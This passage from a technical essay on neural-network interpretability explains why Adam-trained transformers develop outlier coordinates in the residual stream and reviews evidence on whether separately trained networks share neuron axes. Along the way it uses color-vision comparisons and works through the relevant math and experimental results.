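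Such gains can help a scientist find the cone axes, but people don't see colors along those axes, as the subjects' descriptions of olo suggested. If reddish light has lowered the gain of the L cones, a gray card looks slightly greenish for a while, and the observer can't tell that one receptor signal has weakened. For color, then, the first step of the argument for neurons is true but its conclusion is false, at least if the reader is the person who sees the color.

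The comparison with cones can't be used to test the middle step, because genes determine what each cone responds to and the cones don't learn to line up with useful categories. Training a network changes the weights that feed each neuron, so features can move onto the neuron axes. In the early layers of language models, hardly any transcoder units match a neuron, so in this respect those layers resemble the retina more than the late layers do.

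## Rotating the residual stream of a transformer

A transformer applies an activation function to each neuron in an MLP layer but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, so its design gives no reason to expect a coordinate to be more meaningful than a random direction. Yet in many trained language models, a few coordinates have values many times larger than the others. The main cause seems to be the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

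### Why a rotated model computes the same function

Let **h** be the residual stream at one position in a text. A layer reads the stream through a matrix *A*, applies some nonlinear computation *f*, and adds the result back through a matrix *B*:

**h**′ = **h** + *B f*(*A***h**)

Suppose we rotate the stream, so that it holds *R***h** instead of **h**. To compensate, we replace *A* with *AR*⁻¹ and *B* with *RB*. The layer now produces

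*R***h** + *RB f*(*AR*⁻¹*R***h**) = *R*(**h** + *B f*(*A***h**)) = *R***h**′

The function *f* receives the same numbers as before, so every neuron in the layer has the same activation, and the new stream is the old one rotated. Attention heads also read from and write to the stream through matrices, so we can rotate those matrices in the same way. We then rotate the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and counter-rotate the unembedding matrix. The model gives the same output as before for every input, although nearly every number in the stream has changed.

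Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with the weights (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. A rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) turns the weights into (2.2, 0.4), and 5 × 2.2 is again 11.

So far, *R* could be any invertible matrix, but normalization narrows the choice. Most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, which is its length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Rotations preserve length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. A map that stretches the space changes the length, so the compensation fails.

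RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned *gain*, which breaks the rotational symmetry. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (1.70, 1.13), which has length 2.04. Its rotated version (5, 0) becomes (2.83, 0), which has length 2.83, so no rotation can turn one result into the other. But a weight matrix always follows, and we can multiply the gains into that matrix before rotating anything. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Because this step is also linear, we can move it into the matrices that write to the stream. After these changes, an ordinary transformer has the full rotational symmetry.

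When researchers call the residual stream's basis privileged, they mean that it stands out statistically. The architecture doesn't depend on that basis, whereas a ReLU layer does depend on its own.

### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in the others. In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why such extreme values should line up with coordinates. If the directions of features were unrelated to the coordinate axes, a large feature would contribute only about 1/√*d* of its size to each of *d* coordinates. In their 200-million-parameter model, whose stream had 1,280 dimensions, that would be about a thirty-sixth.

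They first counted the coordinates in which any value went beyond 6 or −6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them. Because a cutoff like 6 is arbitrary, they then turned to kurtosis. For the coordinates *x*ᵢ of one activation vector, with mean *μ*, it is

kurtosis = average of (*x*ᵢ − *μ*)⁴ / [average of (*x*ᵢ − *μ*)²]²

The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large entries. Take a vector with 1,279 entries of 1 or −1, in about equal numbers, and a single entry of 20. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The squares add up to 1,279 + 400 = 1,679, and the fourth powers to 1,279 + 160,000 = 161,279:

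| | Original coordinates | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average square | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Average fourth power | 126 | about 5.2 |
| Kurtosis | about 73 | about 3 |
| Largest entry | 20 | about 4 |

The rotation preserves the vector's length, so the average square of its coordinates stays the same. It spreads the entry of 20 over all 1,280 coordinates, at about 0.56 each, and every new coordinate becomes a weighted sum of all the old ones.

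If features point in random directions, the coordinates of the activations should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. We can draw a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length 1. This favors no direction, because a cloud of points drawn this way looks the same after any rotation. Each randomly directed feature therefore adds Gaussian draws to the coordinates, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the values dropped to almost exactly 3.

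The test gives little information about most of the axes, though. In our example, the kurtosis was 73 because of a single coordinate. Without it, the kurtosis would be 1, since the remaining entries all have the same size. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses a related measure that ranges from 1, when no coordinate stands out, to the number of dimensions, when one coordinate is far larger than the others. A high score on either measure is evidence that some coordinates are unusual, but the other thousand or so may be no different from random directions.

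### Normalization and rounding errors

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, since it was the only step in the model's forward computation that depended on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and applies a single gain to the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

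Another proposed explanation was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can wipe out the small one's last digits. A model might do better if it kept large and small features in different coordinates. With the modified normalization, the model should have been exactly symmetric under rotation apart from rounding, so rotating it also tested this idea. Random rotations raised the loss (the prediction error) only slightly from its baseline of 3.02, and retraining from a different random start made a larger difference.

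Rounding might still matter during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the *shared-rotation* model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing back. All layers therefore computed in one set of coordinates, while the stream carried information between them in another. In the *independent-rotations* model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one.

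| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where a layer computes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Same coordinates as the stream |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, which are the ones in which the computer stores the weights. If the model kept large and small features apart to protect sums in the stream from rounding, the tails should have been in the stream's coordinates instead. The tails also depended on many layers sharing the same coordinates, and nearly vanished when each layer had its own. Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimizer, Adam, which adjusts each stored weight separately. However, they had not trained a model without Adam and said they couldn't rule out another mechanism.

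### How Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly computes the *gradient*, a list of how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the coordinates of the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them. An optimizer with this property is *rotation-equivariant*. It reaches the same model, up to rotation, whichever coordinates we use.

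Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small but consistent gradients take much larger steps than they would under gradient descent. Squaring breaks the rotational symmetry because the result depends on whether we square or rotate first. With the gradient (3, 4) and the rotation from the earlier example, squaring first gives (9, 16), which rotates to (18.2, 2.4), while rotating first gives (5, 0), which squares to (25, 0).

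Adam's steps differ as well. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), and the same gradient in rotated coordinates, (5, 0), becomes (1, 0). Converted back to the original coordinates, (1, 0) is (0.6, 0.8), which points along the gradient, while (1, 1) doesn't. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) notes that Adam still takes equivalent steps under rotations that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs. These are the same rotations that a tanh layer permits.

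### Evidence that Adam causes the outliers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 with different optimizers. The kurtosis was about 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides by the root of an average squared gradient. It was about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the gradient from a small random batch of data. The SGD model also made the worst predictions, so outliers may be a result of better training.

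A smaller comparison answers that objection. A 12-million-parameter model was trained on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD.

Kaul and colleagues also developed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients with orthogonal matrices and keeps its running averages in the rotated coordinates. Together with a small change to attention, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The attention change alone did not remove the outliers. This result is stronger evidence than the comparison with SGD, because OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately and differs from Adam mainly in which coordinates it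 uses.

### Singh's test of nine optimizers

Singh studied the symmetry itself in a setting simple enough for proofs. Suppose a model uses two matrices *U* and *V* only through their product *UV*ᵀ, as a two-layer linear network does. We can apply the same rotation *Q* to both, giving *UQ* and *VQ*, without changing the product. Singh proved that an optimizer cannot respect this symmetry if it applies one fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the current gradient.

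In the experiment, each optimizer had to reconstruct a hidden 40 by 40 matrix from 462 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the matrix's 1,600 entries. The hidden matrix had rank 3, meaning that all its columns were combinations of just three. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, so the choice among them depended on the optimizer. Singh ran each one from three random starts until it fit the measurements almost perfectly. The error is the distance from the hidden matrix relative to that matrix's size:

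| Optimizer | Rotation-equivariant | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 |
| Signum | No | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 |

Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides every weight's update by the same number. Its success shows that adapting the step size is harmless here if all coordinates share the same step size.

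An optimizer's equivariance determines whether its solution depends on the coordinates, but it matters less for accuracy than the clean split suggests. Singh changed Adam to share its divisor along each row, which restores the symmetry but still gives different rows different step sizes. The error fell only about 30 percent of the way to scalar-Adam's. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and Signum recovered the matrix almost exactly with longer training.

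The same symmetry exists inside a transformer. An attention head multiplies the stream by a query matrix and a key matrix, and its scores depend only on the product of these matrices, so rotating both in the same way leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, in which sums wrap around to zero at 47. Before training, he rotated the heads of one model in each pair, so both models still computed the same function. They then received the same data in the same order. To control for rounding errors, he trained another pair that began with a difference of about one part in ten million and no rotation.

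With Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed by 0.4 percent after one step, more than 10,000 times the difference in the control pair. By the end of training, the query-key products differed by 56 percent. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. Adam's dependence on the coordinates had therefore changed how the model solved the problem, but accuracy differed by at most about 0.2 percentage points between the models in each rotated pair trained with Adam.

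These rotations act inside each attention head, and Singh did not measure outliers in the residual stream. However, the proof that entry-by-entry update rules break the symmetry extends to longer chains of matrices, where a rotation between two neighboring matrices cancels in the same way. The proof shows that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but we need the training comparisons to show whether Adam puts large values on those axes.

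### Muon and the remaining sources of outliers

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a weight matrix's gradient as a whole. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Muon averages the gradients over time, splits the resulting matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and sets all the nonzero stretch factors to 1. This turns *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ into *UV*ᵀ. If we rotate the gradient to *RG*, only *U* changes, becoming *RU*, so the update rotates too, to *RUV*ᵀ.

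In Singh's transformers, the rotated pairs trained with Muon drifted far apart. The control pairs drifted apart by almost the same amount, so the drift came from amplified rounding errors. Large differences at the end of training are therefore not enough to show that an optimizer favors certain axes.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that switching to Muon was not enough to prevent outliers in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two parts of the usual setup still depended on the axes: the separate gains in the normalization layers, and the embedding and unembedding matrices, which people normally still train with Adam. Park and colleagues used one gain for the whole vector and added a learned matrix next to each of the embedding and unembedding matrices to spread large values across coordinates.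 With all these changes, excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard training, and the model stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens.

This result also limits what we can conclude from the 2023 LayerNorm experiment. That experiment removed the separate gains but still trained all the weights with Adam, which can produce outliers without them. It could therefore show that the gains weren't necessary for outliers, but not that the gains don't cause them too.

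### What the large values do

Adam's dependence on the axes explains why the large values line up with coordinates, but not why the model needs large values. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the large values control the size of the other coordinates. In models such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, they found a few fixed coordinates that are large for nearly every token, whatever the text. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root mean square, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others.

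In our vector of 1,280 entries, the outlier of 20 raises the root mean square to 1.15, so the entries of size 1 shrink to 0.87. If the outlier grows to 100, they shrink to 0.34. The outlier becomes 34 after the division, but the model can suppress it with a small gain. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the gain for the outlier coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. A gain of 0.004 would reduce the 34 to 0.13.

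Interventions support this account. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 in a model with 2 billion parameters, training broke down. When they instead gave a model an explicit way to rescale its activations after normalization, the largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. They still used Adam, so Adam by itself doesn't determine how large the outliers become. The best explanation of all these results is that normalization makes a large component useful, and coordinate-wise training aligns it with an axis. Qiu and colleagues do not know why training benefits from the rescaling.

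Which axis an outlier lands on is largely a matter of chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied a related kind of outlier, extreme values that occur mostly at the first token of a text. They compared three copies of the language model Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. The coordinates with the largest values were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the copy whose training they followed, the top coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

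McClendon and colleagues also used measurements to explain why these coordinates stay large. The raw gradients were too weak to stop weight decay from shrinking them, but Adam divides gradients by their typical size, which made the updates strong enough to counteract the decay.

### Whether the optimizer's axes are readable

An outlier coordinate is easy to predict but carries almost no information about the input. If its value is around 1,000 for nearly every token, a person can guess the next value quite well but can't use it to tell a sentence about spiders from one about France. Kaul and colleagues suggest that such coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. The extreme values at the first token do indicate that the token is the first.

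*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), however, reports that attention layers in LLaMA-3 write preferentially to certain coordinates of the residual stream, and that the same coordinates recur across layers. Removing parts of this structure showed that the model depends on it. The paper suggests that these coordinates hold features that many layers update, but the removal results are weak evidence for that, because the model would also depend on a coordinate that only rescales the others.

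The kurtosis test doesn't measure whether the remaining coordinates are readable. The closest evidence comes from Godfrey and colleagues, who found that ConvNeXt had more readable coordinates after a random rotation. The stream does contain readable directions, such as those of the J-lens, but researchers find them through the model's vocabulary, not by looking at one coordinate at a time. On present evidence, the strong rotation-invariance claim is wrong about Adam-trained models, because their axes are statistically special. It may still hold in practice for someone reading the stream, since we know of nothing they would lose by ignoring the coordinates.

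Outliers are a practical problem because engineers often save memory by storing activations with only a few bits per number. Suppose we round our example vector to 15 evenly spaced levels between −20 and 20. The levels are 2.86 apart, so every 1 and −1 rounds to zero and only the outlier remains. After a random rotation, the levels only have to run from about −4 to 4, and the rounding error is at most 0.29. The symmetry lets some compression methods apply such rotations to finished models. Park and colleagues instead avoided the problem during training. With 4-bit weights and activations, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

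The XYZ coordinates of color science also matter for practical reasons unrelated to the cones, but the CIE made one of them, Y, a measure of brightness. Nobody assigned meanings to the axes of the residual stream, which are just the coordinates in which a computer stored the weights while the Adam optimizer adjusted them.

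## Whether separately trained networks share axes

The convergent basis hypothesis predicts that networks trained from different random starts will develop matching neurons. If they do, something about the task or the architecture must favor those axes. Most standard methods for comparing networks can't detect such a match, because they depend mainly on the distances between activation vectors, which rotations preserve. One argument for comparing networks by these distances comes from a philosophical dispute in which color was a central example.

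### Churchland's color space and an objection to it

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a color sensation is a point in a space whose axes are the activity levels of a few channels in the visual system. On this view, orange resembles red because their points are close together. Churchland extended the idea from sensations to concepts. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, classifies the theory as holistic, meaning that a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts.

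Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two concepts can be close together only if they are in the same space, and that two people have the same space only if its axes stand for the same properties. Comparing two minds therefore requires knowing when two axes mean the same thing, which is the old problem of when two concepts are the same. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one has a view about its distance from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. One person's space has an axis that the other's lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

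Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we don't need to identify the axes. On their view, two networks represent a set of inputs in the same way if the relative distances between the inputs' activation vectors are the same in both, however many neurons each network has and whatever each neuron does. To measure this, they calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network, then correlated the two lists of distances.

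They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three encodings used the light measured at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity across five units. The fourth used only the sample's position in a list sorted by color. They trained five networks with three hidden neurons on each encoding. The distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the wavelengths. In a second experiment, networks with the same encoding but from 3 to 10 hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.93.

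These results are better evidence about networks of different sizes than about networks with different senses. The decimal and bump encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary encoding correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the list positions were a different kind of input, and in the second experiment, networks trained on them correlated at about 0.3 with networks trained on the wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training. The task also made high correlations likely, because any network that separates five groups has short distances within groups and long ones between them. Two networks could therefore separate the same categories and correlate highly while arranging the reds differently.

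Fodor and Lepore objected that an axis of a neural space is the activity of a neuron, while an axis of a semantic space is a property such as hardness, so similar brain states need not have similar meanings. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also has an axis for animacy and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts match on every axis they share and still seem quite different. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but we can still use distances to compare networks. The main limitation for that purpose is that Laakso and Cottrell avoided the question of axes, so we can't use their results to determine whether separately trained networks share them.

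### Two measures that ignore rotation

Neuroscientists now use a general form of this method called *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They record how a brain or a network responds to a set of stimuli, make a table of how much its responses differ for each pair of stimuli, and correlate that table with another system's. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) write in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that such a table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons".

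*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares products instead of distances. Let *X* be a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The entries of *XX*ᵀ are the products of every pair of activation vectors, multiplied neuron by neuron and added up. If *Y* is the same kind of matrix for a second network, the linear version of CKA is

CKA = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

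The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A rotation *Q* turns *X* into *XQ*, and *XQ*(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, so CKA stays the same. RSA with ordinary distances does too, because we can calculate every distance from *XX*ᵀ. (A common version of RSA correlates activation vectors across neurons. It is not exactly invariant, because it subtracts each vector's average over the neurons, and that average depends on the axes.)

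Suppose a network has one neuron for color and one for shape, and we rotate its activations by 45 degrees:

| Picture | Color neuron, shape neuron | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Green circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Green square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

In both columns, pictures that differ in one property are 2 apart, and pictures that differ in both are 2.83 apart. CKA and distance-based RSA therefore give the two networks a perfect similarity score, even though no neuron in the rotated network responds to color or shape alone.

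In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the activations of many networks into one shared space, then tested the alignment on 5,000 new images. Depending on the model, an image's vector was closest to the same image's vector in another vision model 64 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent by chance. The networks therefore share much of their geometry. But the test can't show that their axes are arbitrary, because a method that allows any rotation would also succeed if the neurons already matched.

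### Matching neurons one by one

To test whether neurons match, we need a measure whose score stays the same when the neurons are reordered but can change when the representation is rotated. *Soft Matching Distance* starts from the simplest such measure, which pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to maximize the average correlation between partners. In the four-picture example, each original neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with its partner after the rotation, so the score falls from 1 to 0.71.

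One-to-one pairing only works if the networks are the same size. For other cases, the paper treats matching as a transport problem. Each of the *N*ₓ neurons in the first network has 1/*N*ₓ units of weight to distribute among the neurons of the second, and each of those *N*ᵧ neurons has to receive 1/*N*ᵧ. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight sent from one to the other, the score is

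soft matching score = maximum over *P* of Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ

Matching each neuron to its best partner would be easier, but it would make large networks seem similar to almost any other network. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and Z contains copies of all six. Best-partner matching scores both X and Y as perfect matches to Z. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in the smaller network.

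The paper uses this score to test whether networks converge on the same axes. It compares pairs of image classifiers that differed in initial random weights, architecture or training data, while gradually rotating the activations of one network in each pair. Contrary to the strong rotation-invariance claim, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in early and late layers and in all three comparisons. The networks' axes were therefore more similar than expected by chance, though far from identical.

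Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the search to brains. They found axes that were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. The agreement with networks is informative because their training does not specify that faces or food matter to people. They also report that the shared axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes would, which fits the efficiency argument for one variable per neuron.

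A follow-up tested whether these axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers. They rewarded some networks for matching the neurons of a reference network in a chosen layer, and penalized others for matching them. The networks trained to match were more accurate whichever layer was chosen, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that shared axes help because activation functions act on each neuron separately.

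The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The soft matching score also depends on what information a layer contains, so a network that doesn't match the reference's neurons may also have to lose useful information. A better control would reward some networks for matching a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information on different axes.

### Why two solutions to a hard task might have to match

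In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that networks must share axes under certain conditions. The title refers to the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. The proof concerns the values **z** that enter a layer's activation function in two networks, A and B.

The layers are *weakly aligned* if **z**ᴮ = *T***z**ᴬ + **a** for every input, where the matrix *T* and vector **a** are fixed and *T* maps different vectors to different vectors. They are *strongly aligned* if each neuron in A has its own counterpart in B with the same value up to a scaling factor. A rotated copy of a layer is usually weakly but not strongly aligned with the original.

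By the first theorem, if A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the neurons that the task uses in the earlier layer must be strongly aligned. To see why, suppose A has two neurons with values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and B has the same two values rotated by 45 degrees. We keep *z*₂ at 1 and increase *z*₁ from −2 to 2:

| *z*₁ | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
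| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

Between −1 and 0, A's output stays the same while B's changes, so the layers are no longer weakly aligned after ReLU. The next layer can't restore the alignment unless it gives zero weight to the neuron in B that changed.

The general argument uses the kink in ReLU's graph. The next layer's values bend wherever a neuron's value crosses zero, which happens at *z*₁ = 0 for A but at −1 and 1 for B. If the slope changes by **v** at a bend, a matrix *T* turns that change into *T***v**, which can't be zero if *T* loses no information. So *T* can't remove a bend or move it. For the next layers to be weakly aligned, both networks must then bend at the same inputs, and each neuron in A must have a counterpart in B that crosses zero at the same inputs. Because the earlier layers are weakly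 aligned, we can write both neurons' values as linear functions, plus constants, of the same vector. Two such functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, which is strong alignment.

A neuron counts as *used* only if its value crosses zero for some inputs and the next layer gives it some weight. If a group of neurons always have positive values, they never reach the bend in the activation function, so we could rotate the whole group and let the next layer undo the rotation.

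Yamins and Nayebi define a task's hardness as the smallest number of neurons, *m*, that a network of the given design must use to reach a certain accuracy. If the layer has *d* neurons, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must have partners. In a layer of 100 neurons, this guarantees partners for at least 60 percent of them if the task needs 60 neurons, but only 10 percent if it needs 10. Another version of the theorem allows weak alignment to be approximate. This lowers the guaranteed fraction, but Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated by how much for real architectures.

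### How agreement spreads to earlier layers

Weak alignment at two successive layers is a strong assumption. The second theorem needs it only at the last layer being compared, plus a condition called *minimality*, which roughly means that no layer has redundant neurons. Each value in the last layer is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs of the layer before. If A and B are weakly aligned at the last layer, the same function of the input can be written as two such sums, one using A's neurons and one using B's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks the terms of the two sums generally have to match, so the earlier layer is strongly aligned. The same argument then applies to the layer before that, and so on toward the input, a process they call *zippering*. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

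The argument would fail for networks with redundant neurons. For example, a network can pass on a number *x* as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), or as ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(−*x* − 1) − 1. Both expressions equal *x* for every input, but the neurons switch on or off at *x* = 0 in the first and at *x* = −1 in the second. Two networks could therefore have identical outputs without matching neurons.

Nobody knows how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in a layer, since larger models keep improving, but they don't measure this. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, provide some evidence against the exact version of the theorem. They trained 20 copies of an image classifier from different random starts and found the principal components of each layer, which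 are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They tried to predict each component from a weighted sum of another copy's activations. Most of the 36,596 components were specific to one network, so weak alignment failed for most dimensions. A small set was predictable from every copy, and these components were also the most similar to activity in human visual cortex.

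The theorem could still apply to the dimensions that the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi describe earlier measurements on networks similar to AlexNet, in which different copies were nearly weakly aligned before each ReLU, much less so after it, and close again at the next layer. They attribute the weaker alignment after ReLU to information specific to each copy, which the next layer's weights remove. But if all the neurons matched up to positive scaling, ReLU would not reduce the alignment. The neurons in real networks therefore match only partially, as the soft matching results also suggest.

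In transformers, the argument applies to the neurons in MLP layers and, in a modified form, to the attention heads. It doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where only weak alignment spreads from layer to layer. Yamins and Nayebi think this is why Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found little sign of shared axes in vision transformers.

Two networks can also share all their axes and still score low on the usual similarity measures, so a low score doesn't prove that their axes differ. Suppose one network has a color neuron and a shape neuron, and another has four copies of the color neuron and one of the shape neuron. The extra copies increase the distance between a red circle and a green circle from 2 to 4, while a red circle and a red square stay 2 apart. Across four pictures (a circle and a square, each in red and green), the correlation between the two networks' distances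 is 0.65. The soft matching score is 0.7, because some of the shape neuron's weight has to go to the extra color neurons. Yamins and Nayebi count copies as one axis, so by their definition the two networks agree completely.

### Whether shared axes have to be readable

The theorem doesn't require matching neurons to make sense to a person. If a neuron in A responds to a mixture of dogs and bathtubs, its partner in B responds to the same mixture. *Soft Matching Distance* reports agreement above chance even though most hidden neurons have no known meaning. However, the score is an average over all neurons, so a minority of readable ones, such as edge detectors, could account for much of the agreement.

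Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, looked at shared axes one at a time. They used brain scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs, and divided the activity in each of three visual pathways into 20 components. To do this, they approximated the table of responses *D*, which has a row for each image and a column for each small volume of brain tissue, as a product *RW*. *R* holds each component's response to each image, and *W* holds each component's weight in each volume. Neither may contain negative numbers, which makes the result depend on the axes, so rotating the data gives different components.

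In the ventral pathway, which is involved in recognizing objects, the components that were most consistent between people responded to faces, places, bodies, text and food. In the lateral pathway, they responded to social interactions, implied motion and hand actions. Some of those in the dorsal pathway, which helps guide movement, were harder to interpret, although they met the same standard of consistency. This is modest evidence that an axis can be shared without being readable. The components are combinations of many neurons, and someone may still find a good description for the obscure ones.

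The cone axes are a clearer example, since people with typical color vision share them but don't perceive colors along them. People share these axes because they inherit similar pigment genes. Two networks that start from different random weights have no equivalent of those genes, so if their axes agree, the cause is probably the task, the architecture or the training procedure.

### Matching colors by their distances alone

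Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids identifying axes, but it requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, removed that requirement too. They had 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness rate how different the two colors in a pair looked, using pairs drawn from 93 colors. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, describing each color only by its hex code, the six-character code that web designers use. For comparison, they calculated the differences between colors in RGB and in LAB, a color space that the CIE designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences.

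They then removed the color names and searched for the best way to match the two sets of 93 points using only the distances within each set:

minimum over Γ of Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

*D*ᵢⱼ is the difference between colors *i* and *j* in one set, *D*′ₖₗ is the difference between colors *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the search matches *i* to *k*. The sum is small if every pair of colors is about as far apart as the pair it matches. Kawakita and colleagues used the names again only at the end, to count how many colors the search had matched to themselves:

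| Compared with people with typical color vision | Correlation of the differences | Correct matches out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

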